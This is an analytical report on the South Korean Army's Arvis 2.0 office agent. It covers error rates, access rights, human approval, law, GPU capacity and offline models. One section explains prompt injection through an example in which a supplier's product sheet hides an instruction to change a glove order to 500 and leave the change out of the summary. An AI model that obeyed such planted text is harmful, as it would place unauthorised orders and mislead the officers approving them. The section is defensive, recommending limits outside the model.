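In December 2025, 안 and colleagues proposed an agent that was closer to the work planned for Arvis 2.0. It was designed for DELIIS, the armed forces' integrated logistics information system, which they criticised for its complicated interface and the mental effort it demands of users. The agent would combine a language model with retrieval and automate tasks. They tested the idea in a rule-based simulation with 35,000 mock records, where the agent needed 80 percent fewer steps to reach information and cut the processing time for mid-term planning by more than 90 percent.

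The reduction in steps is believable, but much of it follows from the design. If a user normally clicks through ten screens to find a stock figure and a text box replaces most of them, the number of steps will fall whether or not the answer is right. The simulation usefully shows how much of the present work is getting to the data.

A rule-based simulation cannot show how the agent would perform with real users, because the researchers decide in advance how the system responds to each situation. Real logistics staff misspell part numbers, ask for two things at once and change their minds. Real records contain duplicates and outdated codes that mock records may lack. A language model can also misread a clear request, which a fixed rule will not do. Without users, the simulation also leaves out the time they would spend checking the agent's work and the possibility that they would distrust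 it and go back to the old screens.

Even a real 90 percent cut in processing time would save a planner less than 90 percent of the working day. As a made-up example, suppose a planning job takes 10 hours, including 4 hours of collecting and processing data. Cutting those 4 hours by 90 percent leaves 24 minutes, so the whole job takes 6.4 hours. If the planner then spends an hour checking the agent's figures, the total is 7.4 hours, a saving of 26 percent, which would still be very welcome in an understaffed office.

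### How errors compound over several steps

An agent has to get every step of a task right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent of one another, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a five-step task correctly only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At 95 percent per step, the figure is 77 percent.

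| Success rate of each step | Five steps all correct | Ten steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent would need to succeed at each step about 98 percent of the time to get 90 percent of five-step tasks right. This is one reason an organisation can be satisfied with a chatbot but disappointed by an agent that uses the same model.

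Errors are rarely independent in practice. An order for an item with an outdated code might cause trouble at every step, while an order for gloves causes none. An agent with a 90 percent success rate per step would complete 90 percent of its five-step tasks if all the errors fell on the same few requests, but only 50 percent if every error fell on a different request. The 59 percent figure lies between these limits and is a reasonable starting point for an untested agent.

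Checking each step can make the agent much more likely to complete the whole task. Suppose that a check catches 80 percent of errors, never rejects a correct step, and lets the agent retry once after a caught error, with the same 90 percent chance of success. Each step then succeeds 97.2 percent of the time, and all five succeed 87 percent of the time.

The check works best if it doesn't depend on the model that made the mistake, because a model that misread a request may misread it again when checking its own work. Ordinary software can confirm that an item code exists, that an order is within the unit's allowance and that the quantity on the form matches the request. It can't determine whether the sergeant meant gloves for 30 soldiers or 30 boxes of gloves, so a person still has to review the draft.

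### Access rights for an agent

Role-based access control becomes more important when an assistant can act. It is safer for the agent to work with the rights of the person who made the request, so that it can't do anything that the person couldn't do alone. Giving the agent one account that can open everything is simplest for developers, but a private could then use the agent to get a record that the private isn't allowed to open.

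The rights also need to distinguish between reading, drafting and submitting. In the gloves example, the agent could read stock levels and save a draft for the sergeant, but it could submit the order only after the supply officer approved it. Kim Deok-jin argued that the military has to decide how much authority an agent receives, where the system stops it and how people control it. Kim thought the armed forces could use their strict security arrangements to control agents, by setting in advance which data and systems an agent may reach and keeping it within those limits.

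The Army's equipment plans make separation more important. The single terminal 오 described would handle personnel and logistics work, drone control and target processing. If an office agent ran on that terminal, it would need to be blocked from the drone and targeting software, however a soldier worded a request.

Access rights on individual records do not solve every problem, because harmless records can become sensitive when combined. At the September seminar, Lee Dong-chan of the company Miso Information Technology warned that joining military datasets could create new secrets, and recommended a security review even after identifying details are removed. For example, someone might work out from a leave list, a vehicle repair schedule and a fuel order which week a unit will be at its weakest. An agent that gathers information from several systems to complete a form combines records much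 more often than a clerk who logs in to each system separately.

### Human approval and logs

Requiring a person's approval is the most direct protection against an agent's mistakes, but it works only if the person checks carefully. An officer who has approved 100 correct drafts in a row will probably spend less time on the next one. Too many warnings also make people less attentive. The Defence Ministry's computing agency (국방전산정보원) reports that improvements to its fault-monitoring tool cut the false alarm rate from 54 percent to 1 percent and relieved the staff's fatigue with alerts.

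An office agent should therefore ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. Looking up stock needs no approval, and a draft that the sergeant can delete probably needs none either. The agent should ask before placing an order that spends money or changing a soldier's personnel record. The approval screen should show the values that the software will submit, because a summary written by the model could repeat or hide a mistake in the form.

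Logs let people find out afterwards what happened. A useful log would contain the original request, the documents the model read, every tool it used with the inputs and results, and the name of the person who approved the action. If 1,800 pairs of gloves arrived, the Army could check whether the sergeant had typed the wrong number, the stock tool had returned bad data or the model had added two zeros. Each fault has a different fix. The agent should not be able to edit or delete the log, and someone has to read it regularly, since many errors are too small for anyone to complain about.

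### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent also needs protection against prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a document hoping that a language model will follow them. The attack is possible because a model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and has no completely reliable way to tell them apart.

Suppose a supplier sends the unit a product sheet for gloves that contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to change the quantity to 500 and leave the change out of the summary. The sergeant sees a normal product sheet, but the software extracts the hidden text along with the rest, and the model may follow the instruction. A retrieval chatbot would then give a misleading answer, while an agent could order 500 pairs.

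A closed network reduces this risk but does not remove it. An attacker can't send text to the agent directly over the internet, but invoices, product sheets and letters of complaint reach military offices from outside. A dishonest insider could also add an instruction to a shared document. The budget review system that 이 and 김 proposed would extract text from accounting documents, and any text that looked like an instruction would go to the language model along with the figures.

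안 and colleagues included protection against prompt injection in their design for DELIIS, along with role-based access. Developers often instruct the model to treat documents only as information, and filter for suspicious sentences. Both help, but an attacker can keep rewording the hidden instruction until one version gets through. Limits outside the model are more dependable. If the ordering software rejects any quantity above the unit's allowance and the supply officer sees the real number before approving it, the hidden instruction does little harm even when the model follows it.

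### The AI Basic Act and military rules

Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, exempts AI that organisations develop and use only for national defence or national security, if a presidential decree specifies it. The exemption therefore doesn't automatically cover every program on a military computer.

The exclusion may or may not cover Arvis. The Army built it for its own use, which favours exclusion. But armies handle leave requests and supply orders much as other large public bodies do, and Arvis may run on a general-purpose language model developed for civilian use. It is unclear whether the Defence Ministry treats Arvis as excluded.

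Parliament amended the Act in December 2025. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the provisions that promote the use of AI in the public sector were due to take effect on 21 July 2026. Even if they cover the Army, they are unlikely to determine how carefully it must test an agent, because they are meant to encourage adoption.

It is also unclear which military rules on AI would apply to Arvis in place of the Act. Other laws would still apply if Arvis were excluded from the Act. The Military Secret Protection Act, for example, restricts access to military secrets and their disclosure, whatever software an office uses. But that law does not determine how many mistakes an agent may make with leave records, which actions need a person's approval or who is responsible for an order that nobody approved. The Army would have to settle these questions in its own regulations, and publishing the unclassified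 parts would make it much easier for outsiders to judge Arvis 2.0.

### How quickly the military should deploy agents

Kim Deok-jin proposed that the armed forces introduce agents in stages. They would start with administration and welfare in rear areas, where much of the work is repetitive, and move to command and staff work once the agents ran reliably. The battlefield and weapons would come last. Arvis 2.0, an assistant for administrative tasks, would belong to the first stage.

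Companies that sell defence AI want the military to move faster. Kim Tae-hyung of Konan Technology told the September seminar that waiting was a lost opportunity rather than preparation. Jeon Tae-gyun, who runs the company SIA and sits on a government advisory committee on AI, argued that companies should prove their technology in real military settings, starting with products that are ready now. Kim Min-sung of MakinaRocks would deploy a system at 70 percent performance and improve it in use.

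These positions are closer than they sound, because Kim Tae-hyung also recommended starting with small tasks, such as saving intelligence analysts from opening a map whenever a report mentions an unfamiliar place. The main disagreement is over how reliable a system must be before soldiers depend on it, and the required reliability changes when the system can take actions.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much it changes. Suppose that filling in a supply order by hand takes 20 minutes, reviewing an agent's draft takes 4 minutes, and a faulty draft costs another 25 minutes to correct. Suppose too that the reviewer catches every fault. If *P* is the probability that the whole draft is right, the average saving in minutes is

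$$20-4-25\,(1-P)$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step of a five-step task right 95 percent of the time saves about 10 minutes per order. At 90 percent it saves about 6 minutes. At 70 percent, only 17 percent of the drafts are right, and each order takes about 5 minutes longer than by hand. Kim Min-sung's comment about 70 percent referred to defence AI in general, not to each step of an agent's task. A search tool that is right 70 percent of the time can still be useful if users can quickly recognise a bad result.

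There is good evidence that developers need early contact with users. 김 described the experience of Choi Hee-myung, a colonel in the Defence Intelligence Command, with a project during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the military and the contractor couldn't easily meet, the military sent a list of the functions it needed. The finished product was of limited use because the two sides had understood the work differently. Later, researchers from the Agency for Defense Development spent a week working the same hours as the analysts, and only then understood why the analysts had asked for certain functions. The Army developed Arvis itself, so its developers should find it easier to sit with the clerks who use it.

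Early use can also give developers data they cannot get any other way. According to 김, MakinaRocks used public data to build the first model for a system that supports operations at general outposts, then retrained it on data collected in use. An office agent could improve in the same way from officers' corrections to its drafts.

But an Army official in the seminar audience had once assumed that the military could simply adopt South Korea's advanced commercial technology, and had found that none of it was usable straight away. The official explained that communications become more limited at brigade and battalion level, and that connections can fail during operations. An agent that loses its connection during a task might leave an order unfinished or, if it starts again from the beginning, submit it twice.

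Choi (2026), in a study of AI in the South Korean military, gives more serious reasons not to hurry. Imperfect AI can make a crisis harder to interpret, and faster decisions leave less time to communicate with the other side. These risks concern military operations rather than paperwork such as ordering gloves, but they support deciding separately whether to extend AI from administration to command, which fits Kim Deok-jin's stages.

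For administration, the Army could address much of both arguments by deploying Arvis 2.0 early but letting it only prepare drafts at first. Officers would check and submit every form, and the log would record each correction. After a few months, the Army would know which tasks the agent handled well and could let it submit those itself. If the agent completed 300 typical leave requests in a row without an error, the Army could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on such requests was below 1 percent. A single unit might take many months to process that many requests, but a division could do it much sooner.

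## Training and the AI device worn by soldiers

### What "boosts training" refers to

The headline of Hwang's report on the October demonstration credits Arvis with boosting training as well as cutting paperwork. This may refer to the indirect benefit that Hwang described in December, in which leaders use the time saved on paperwork for combat training. In that case, Arvis itself would handle only the paperwork. It is unclear whether any unit also uses Arvis in lessons or exercises, and there is no public measurement of its effect on training.

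Time saved on paperwork can be used for training only if the soldiers and the facilities they need are available. Suppose Arvis saves a sergeant two hours a week. If 30 soldiers were free but had no instructor, the sergeant could teach them for those two hours, which would provide 60 soldier-hours of instruction. If the soldiers were on guard duty, or another unit had booked the firing range, the saved time would provide none.

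An assistant like Arvis could also help with training directly. A sergeant could enter the number of soldiers, the ammunition available and the days when the range is free, and get back a draft schedule for the company commander to approve. Before a first-aid lesson, an instructor could ask for the manual's passage on tourniquets and ten questions to test the class. After an exercise, an officer could paste in the observers' notes and ask which mistakes came up most often. This last use would need the most care, because the summary would leave out anything the observers hadn't written down, such as a squad losing radio contact.

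The Army does use AI in exercises, but to practise fighting with it. Bahk (2026), in *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*, described an exercise in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, two weeks before the Arvis demonstration. The Army flew 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types, which found simulated enemy positions and sent live video to a command post. An AI decision-support system recommended weapons, and a battalion commander then ordered strikes with mortars and suicide drones. The exercise does not show that AI made the soldiers' training better. Nor would the planned trial of the Defence Ministry's GeDAI, which Jung reported would be the first generative AI in a joint exercise with the United States if the trial went ahead.

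Software can improve training more directly through virtual reality, which lets soldiers repeat situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. The Korea Military Academy, which educates future Army officers, has held tactical training sessions in virtual reality. Financial News' *ETRI-Korea Military Academy to Develop AI-Based Future Defense Technologies* (2026) reported in September that the academy had agreed to joint AI research with ETRI, an electronics and telecommunications research institute. The aim is to give soldiers real-time information about their surroundings.

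### What a fair test would compare

A fair evaluation would compare similar units with and without Arvis over the same months, record how many hours each soldier trained, and then test skills such as shooting, first aid and map reading. Examiners should not know which units had used Arvis. Soldiers should also take the tests without the assistant, since someone who looks up every answer may do well with it but remember little.

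To measure the two benefits separately, the Army could randomly assign companies to four groups. One group would get only the paperwork functions, one only the help with lessons and planning, one both, and one neither. Random assignment would make it unlikely that the most enthusiastic commanders all end up in the same group.

The test would need a fair number of companies. A standard formula for the number in each of two groups is

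$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *σ* is the typical spread (standard deviation) of the companies' average scores, and *δ* is the smallest improvement worth detecting. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. If the spread is 5 points and the Army wants to detect a gain of 3 points (both numbers are invented), it needs 44 companies with Arvis and 44 without. The same 88 companies could fill all four groups, with 22 in each, if neither benefit changes the size of the other. Comparing two companies at the 9th Infantry Division would show very little. Since the Army plans to convert its units to smart units in phases from 2027, it could choose the order by lottery and compare the early units with those still waiting.

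The Brazilian Air Force has started work on a test of this general kind. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot study with the force's image analysts, who examine pictures for military targets. The researchers compared the analysts with AI on a test of doctrine and measured how much mental effort the analysts needed to write target reports by hand. In the full study, the same analysts are to work under every condition.

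The Korean Army could copy the practice of measuring the work before introducing the assistant. Testing the same people with and without an assistant suits a reporting task better than a lesson, because a soldier who has learned first aid with an assistant can't unlearn it and start again without one. A test of teaching therefore needs separate groups.

### The device on the mannequin

It is unclear whether the smartphone-like device that the Army showed in Goyang is part of Arvis. The caption to Hwang's photograph calls it an "on-device AI system" and does not name Arvis. The device could run a smaller version of Arvis or an unrelated model. A phone could also connect to Arvis running on a server, but the Army presented this system as on-device.

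It is also unclear which model the device runs and what tasks it performs. Wearing it on the chest would leave a soldier's hands free for a weapon or a stretcher, which suggests that the Army is considering using it in the field. It's impossible to tell from a mannequin whether a soldier could read the screen in sunlight or use the device with gloves on, or whether it would recognize speech next to a running engine.

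### Why a soldier needs a model that works offline

In *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue that air-gapped systems, such as models on a closed network, are a strategic necessity because using models in the cloud raises concerns about security, privacy and control over data. But soldiers can't use a server on a closed network if they can't connect to it.

In the field, hills can block a radio signal and an enemy can jam it. Sending a signal can also be dangerous, because an enemy with the right equipment can locate its source. A soldier hiding near the border may prefer not to send a question about a radio fault, even when the connection is good.

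A central server also creates a single point of failure. If 1,000 soldiers depend on one server, losing it cuts off all of them, whereas if each soldier's phone runs its own model, a broken phone affects only that soldier. Choi warns that highly networked military systems are vulnerable to electronic warfare and to attacks on critical hubs, and that such attacks can raise the risk of escalation even when the attacker intends only a limited effect.

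A smaller model on the phone can help when the connection to a server is unreliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large model on the server is right 90 percent of the time, the small one is right 75 percent of the time, and the connection works 70 percent of the time. A soldier who relies only on the server gets correct answers to 63 percent of questions, compared with about 86 percent for one who uses the phone's model when the connection fails.

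But the phone also gives soldiers wrong answers when they would otherwise have had no answer. A 75 percent success rate may be good enough for translating a road sign, but it would be far too low for a rule on handling explosives, where the soldier should call someone or wait.

### What fits on a phone

A language model's parameters are the numbers that it learned in training. The memory they take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. For a model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each, this gives

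$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000\times 4\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}}=1{,}500{,}000{,}000\ \text{bytes}=1.5\ \text{gigabytes}$$

A modern phone with 8 or 12 gigabytes of memory has room for this alongside its operating system and maps. At 16 bits per parameter, which is common on larger computers, the same model would take 6 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters would take 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits, too much for such a phone.

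Quantization stores parameters in fewer bits by rounding them. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. If they are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the gap between neighbours is about 0.13, and a parameter of 0.30 becomes 0.33. Each error is small, but the model uses billions of rounded numbers for every token. Developers reduce these errors by giving each small group of parameters its own scale. One 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters raises the total from 1.5 to about 1.7 gigabytes. The phone also needs some memory for the text of the conversation.

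Quantization also makes the model faster. To generate each token, a phone has to read nearly all the model's parameters from memory. A phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second can generate at most 40 tokens a second with a 1.5-gigabyte model, and at most 10 with the 6-gigabyte version. A long conversation would still drain the battery, which matters to a soldier who may not be able to recharge it for days.

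The main loss comes from having fewer parameters. A small model generally stores fewer facts than a large one and is more likely to fail to follow a long instruction or a problem with several steps. It may translate a simple order well but mistranslate a rare abbreviation or a sentence that ends with an exception.

Retrieval can supply some of the missing facts, and the documents take up little space. If each of the roughly 600 doctrinal publications that Moon and colleagues counted had 200 pages of 1,000 Korean characters, at three bytes per character, the collection's text would take up 360 megabytes. Keeping the collection current and secret would be harder than storing it. A phone that has been offline for a month may hold outdated rules, and an enemy who captures the phone may get the whole collection.

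### An offline chatbot for a missile control console

*Implementation of an On-Device AI Chatbot System* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assistant, a chatbot for the console of an air-gapped control centre. The researchers work on command and control for surface-to-air missiles at the arms maker LIG Nex1. Operators of such consoles have had to search PDF manuals, often several hundred pages long, to learn how the system works or how to maintain it.

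The chatbot draws its answers from the user manual, and its language software is light enough to run in that closed setting. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of its answers and the relevance of the manual pages linked to them, and reported that the quality of its question answering was high.

It makes sense to measure the accuracy of answers and page references separately. If an operator asks how to restart a display, the chatbot might give the right steps but cite the wrong page, and the operator would waste time trying to confirm them. It might also cite the right page but give the wrong steps, which a careful operator could catch by checking the page. For a small model, a reliable page reference may be more useful than a slightly better answer.

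The study makes it more believable that a useful assistant can run without a server, at least when it covers only one manual. It is weaker evidence for the device in Goyang, because a phone on a soldier's chest gets hot, wet and short of battery, while a console stays in one place with a steady power supply. The two measurements assess the quality of answers, not how quickly operators repair a fault or how much they learn. The researchers also tested their own system, which they designed for a type of equipment their employer makes.

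*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a civilian system that manages with modest hardware in another way. Engineers at two gas power plants use the assistant to investigate alarms and sudden shutdowns, and it runs on a single server inside the plant. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, controls how a shutdown signal is traced back through the control system to its possible causes. This leaves the model less to do, and the number of calls to it doesn't grow with the length of the trace. The assistant can read plant data but can't operate anything.

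A soldier's phone could divide the work the same way. If a radio failed, a fixed program could run through the manual's checks in order, and a small model would only have to interpret the soldier's question and explain the next check.

### Tactical phones and the security worry

The tactical phone that Samsung SDS and its partners are developing for the Defence Ministry will use on-device AI and control drones from different manufacturers, Kim reported in August 2026. Until now each type of drone has needed its own control equipment. The phone is also meant to interpret between Korean and a foreign language during operations with US forces.

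The phone is one of 20 Defense AX projects that share 40 billion won of government money through 2027. The ministry plans to test the results in real units before extending them across the armed forces. It is unclear whether the device demonstrated in Goyang came from the phone project, which had started less than three months earlier.

The Army calls another device, the single terminal planned for its smart units, "Tactical Edition". Samsung has supplied the US Army with a phone called the Samsung Tactical Edition since 2018. The shared name suggests a connection with Samsung, but it does not establish that the South Korean Army has chosen Samsung's phone or that either device will run Arvis.

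Kim reported that security concerns long made the South Korean military reluctant to use smartphones for tactical purposes. Malicious software could use a phone's camera, microphone, satellite positioning receiver and radios to reveal where a unit is and what its soldiers are saying. An enemy could also find a lost phone with its maps and messages still on it. Support for tactical phones is reportedly growing within the military as drones and AI change how armies fight.

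On-device AI removes one of these risks, because the soldier's questions don't have to leave the phone. It doesn't reduce the others, and a phone that controls a drone still has to transmit. The tactical phone will have its own military security system, separate from that of civilian smartphones. Samsung SDS also makes software that lets an organisation control phones remotely and decide which applications they run. Such software can often erase a stolen phone, but only if the phone can receive the command. Without a signal, protecting the data would depend on encryption and a strong screen lock.

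### Analysing reservists' training records

A separate proposal would use AI to analyse records of past training. Hwang (2026), in *S. Korea military eyes AI to analyze reserve training data*, reported in September that the military was moving to analyse the records of about 1.7 million reservists each year. Reservists are former soldiers whom the country can call up in a war. Βασιλείου (2026), in *Η Νότια Κορέα επιστρατεύει την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη για την επανεκπαίδευση των εφέδρων*, put the whole reserve at about 2.56 million people and described a single system, still under consideration, that would collect and analyse their training data.

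Such a system would identify patterns in results from training centres, and training staff would decide what to change. For example, it might show that 80 percent of reservists pass a first-aid test one year after their last lesson but only 55 percent pass after three years. If staff ruled out other explanations, such as a change in the syllabus between the two groups, the military could schedule an earlier refresher.

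Ordinary statistics can compare pass rates, so finding such patterns may not require a language model. Much of the benefit would come from putting the records into one format. If one centre records test scores and another records only attendance, no software can compare how well they teach.

If the system misjudged the training needs of 1 percent of the reservists who train each year, 17,000 people could get the wrong course or miss one they needed. Reservists would need a way to correct their records. One possible channel is a round-the-clock AI contact centre that 국방전산정보원, the Defence Ministry's computing agency, has worked on. It brings together the offices that handle reservists' enquiries about mobilisation.

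## Running Arvis on 16 GPUs

Arvis 2.0 runs on 16 GPUs from the US chipmaker Nvidia. Hwang reported the number on 8 December 2026, two days before the planned roll-out, citing an anonymous Army official. Eight are A100s, a model introduced in 2020, and previously ran Arvis 1.0. The other eight are H100s, a more powerful model from 2022, which the Defence Ministry gave the Army in September.

Hwang says the shortage of computing power limits the Army's access to advanced models. An official who wants more chips has a reason to stress the shortage, but the official named the types and numbers of chips, which others in the Army and the ministry could check. Having only 16 is also an awkward admission when the Army plans to reorganise every unit around AI.

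### Which models fit in memory

A GPU works quickly only with data in its own memory, so a server needs enough GPU memory for all of a model's parameters. The calculation is the same as for a phone. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs

$$70{,}000{,}000{,}000\times 2\ \text{bytes}=140\ \text{gigabytes}$$

An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers split a large model across several chips, typically the eight in one server, which together have 640 gigabytes. The 70-billion-parameter model fits easily. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, slightly more than the server has.

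Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, so the Army's 16 chips hold either 960 or 1,280 gigabytes in total. DeepSeek R1 would fit if the Army spread it over all of them, but this would be awkward. The H100s would sit idle at each step until the A100s finished their share, the link between two servers is usually slower than the links inside one, and no chip would be free for anything else.

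Compression is a better way to fit a large model. At four bits per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 336 gigabytes, which eight H100s can hold. PyTorchKR's *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026) describes a November Nvidia tutorial for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 464 gigabytes when compressed. Nvidia ran the compressed version on two of its newest GPUs, which have 252 gigabytes each. Eight H100s could hold the same file with 176 gigabytes to spare, but they would probably run it less efficiently because they have no hardware for four-bit calculations and would have to convert the numbers first. The tutorial includes no measurements of the model's accuracy in this setup.

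So the Army can run at least some large models on 16 GPUs. Serving many soldiers at once at a usable speed is likely to be harder.

### How many soldiers can use it at the same time

Each conversation also takes up memory. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for the next one. For many models, the size of this working memory in bytes is

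$$M=2\times L\times H\times D\times b\times T$$

*L* is the number of layers, the successive stages of calculation in the model. *H* is the number of key-value heads, the parallel parts of each layer that store results. The formula starts with 2 because each head stores two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. *D* is the length of each list, known as the head size. *b* is the number of bytes per stored number, and *T* is the number of tokens in the conversation.

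The Army has not disclosed these figures for Arvis, so this example is only illustrative. A 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and store each number in 2 bytes. A conversation of 8,000 tokens, including the passages found by retrieval, would need about 2.6 gigabytes of memory. Eight 80-gigabyte chips would have 500 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for at most 190 such conversations.

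| Chips and model (illustration) | Memory left | Conversations of 8,000 tokens | Conversations of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 80 GB chips, 2 bytes per parameter | 500 GB | 190 | 47 |
| Eight 40 GB chips, 2 bytes per parameter | 180 GB | 68 | 17 |
| Eight 80 GB chips, 4 bits per parameter | 605 GB | 230 | 57 |
| Eight 40 GB chips, 4 bits per parameter | 285 GB | 108 | 27 |

On the larger chips, compressing the model to a quarter of its size makes room for only 40 more short conversations, because conversations already take up most of the memory. Storing the working memory in one byte per number instead of two would raise the maximum from 190 to 381. Some newer models are designed to need far less working memory than the formula gives. However, the software that runs the model also needs some memory, so real capacity would be somewhat lower.

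A server limited to 190 simultaneous conversations can serve more than 190 users, since most people with access are not waiting for an answer at any given moment. Suppose that each answer takes 20 seconds and each soldier asks six questions in the busiest hour. Each soldier then uses the system for two minutes of that hour, so the server could handle 5,700 soldiers if they spaced their questions perfectly. In practice, their questions would sometimes overlap too much, and some soldiers would have to wait, such as when a battalion's clerks all started the same report after the morning meeting.

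As on a phone, the speed at which a chip reads its memory also limits how fast the model can produce text. The 80-gigabyte A100 reads roughly 2,000 gigabytes a second, so reading its full memory once for each token takes 40 milliseconds, which limits each conversation to 25 tokens a second. The fastest version of the H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 42 tokens. This difference is a good reason to run a separate model on each set of chips. For example, the A100s could keep answering simple questions while the H100s handled the new administrative tasks.

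Measured speeds also depend heavily on the software. In the GLM-5.3 test that PyTorchKR described, total output peaked at 607.8 tokens a second with 16 simultaneous requests and fell to 385 with 32. A 400-token answer would therefore take about 11 seconds with 16 requests and 33 seconds with 32. Nvidia classes the setup as experimental, and better software might well remove the drop.

In *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node*, Yoneda (2026) describes how engineers at Fixstars, a company that speeds up software, tuned the similar GLM-5.1 on a server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Before tuning, one request in ten took 59 seconds or longer to produce the first token of its answer. Tuning cut that to 3.8 seconds. A server with eight newer B200s met all of the company's speed targets with 90 users. Fixstars sells this kind of work, but the result suggests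 that a few good engineers could help the Army as much as another server.

### Why an agent needs more tokens than a chatbot

Arvis 2.0 will put a heavier load on the chips than its predecessor did, because an agent calls the model at every step of a task, while a chatbot usually needs only one call. In each call, the model has to process the request, its instructions, the list of tools and the results so far.

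Suppose a chatbot reads 3,000 tokens to answer a question. An agent starts with the same 3,000 and adds 1,000 at each step, as it writes instructions for a tool and receives the result. Over eight steps it reads 3,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 52,000, about 17 times as many as the chatbot. A failed step or a long regulation would add more.

The software can avoid most of the rereading by keeping the agent's working memory on the GPU between steps, but this occupies GPU memory while the agent waits for another system to respond or for an officer to approve a draft. If approval takes an hour, the software must either hold a few gigabytes for that hour or delete them and redo the calculation afterward. Moving the data to ordinary computer memory is a reasonable compromise, though moving it back takes time.

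In the illustration, eight 80-gigabyte chips have room for 190 short conversations at once. At 20 seconds per answer, they could handle up to 34,200 questions an hour. If agent tasks reached 32,000 tokens and took five minutes each, the same chips would have room for 47 at once, or 564 an hour. The agent could still be the better use of the chips, because a completed task may save a sergeant far more time than an answer does. The Army would need to compare the minutes saved per hour of GPU time, which would probably lead it to reserve the agent for long, common tasks and answer simple questions without it.

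### What a closed network protects and costs

If Arvis runs on a closed network, it is limited to its 16 GPUs until someone installs more, because the Army can't rent extra chips over the internet as a company could within minutes. The Army also can't download the best commercial models, since their developers keep them on servers that they control or trust. It would need either an open model or a supplier willing to install a commercial one inside the network.

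The separation protects soldiers' questions, which can be sensitive, as well as documents. If a unit near the border suddenly asked about cold-weather fuel, ammunition transport and cancelled leave, anyone who could read those questions would learn something about its plans. On a closed network, the questions never reach a company's logs. But a single machine connected to both the closed network and the internet could undo the separation.

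The most obvious drawback is duplicated equipment. *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수* (강, 2026) reported that the South Korean military runs separate data centres and AI hardware for its defence network, internet network, battlefield network, weapons research network and various independent networks. Suppose two of these networks have eight GPUs each, and on a busy day one needs twelve and the other needs four. Sixteen GPUs would be exactly enough if the networks could share them, but because they can't, four GPUs sit idle on one network while users wait on the other.

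A closed system also needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and they sit largely unused at night. A commercial provider can sell that idle time to customers elsewhere. The military also has to employ people to maintain the servers and check every new model before it enters the network.

### How the US military buys commercial models

The US military also keeps its networks separate, but it pays companies to provide commercial models on secured platforms. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) announced one such platform in May 2025. The workspace uses software from the company Ask Sage and runs in the US Army's own cloud. Users can choose among OpenAI models on Microsoft's government cloud, Google's Gemini, models from the French company Mistral and several open models. The platform is approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but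 not secret. The US Army planned to extend it by the end of that month to SIPRNET, its network for secret information, and to more highly classified networks.

A closed network therefore rules out ordinary cloud services, but some commercial models can still be used. A supplier can build a cloud inside the secured area if the customer is large enough to make that worthwhile. The US Army's contract with Ask Sage allows orders of up to $49 million over five years.

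The US Army used the Workspace to write the announcement, which gives the example of staff updating 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. At ten minutes each, the work would have taken one person 50,000 hours. The announcement converts this to 5.7 years, which assumes working around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would be 25 years. The comparison leaves out any time staff spent checking the results, which at one minute per description would have added 5,000 hours. The saving would still be large, and Arvis might one day handle this sort of paperwork.

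Soldiers register for the Workspace with their identity cards and get 30 days free, after which their organisation needs a token-based subscription. Buying access this way means the US Army runs short of tokens rather than chips. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* that troops had used up their allowances faster than expected. The US Army can relax such a limit by paying for more tokens, whereas the South Korean Army would have to obtain and install more hardware.

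GenAI.mil is the platform that offers ChatGPT and Grok to the whole US military. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that it added ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026, also for controlled unclassified information. 마 (2026), in *300만 미군 손에 AI 쥐어줬다”…펜타곤 품어버린 오픈AI와 머스크의 ‘그록’*, described the expansion as putting AI in the hands of three million personnel, but that is the number allowed to use the platform, not the number of active users. The US Army's announcement of the Workspace doesn't give a number of users either.

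Even with this access to commercial clouds, the US Army wants models that run locally. The US Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) introduced Project ARIA, in which the service develops AI tools with technology companies. One team is building a "model armory" to supply models for use anywhere from data centres to front-line equipment, including where an enemy blocks communications. Another is making agents for the US Army's budget process, partly to free soldiers and civilians from paperwork. A third is working on an agent that predicts which vehicle parts a depot will need.

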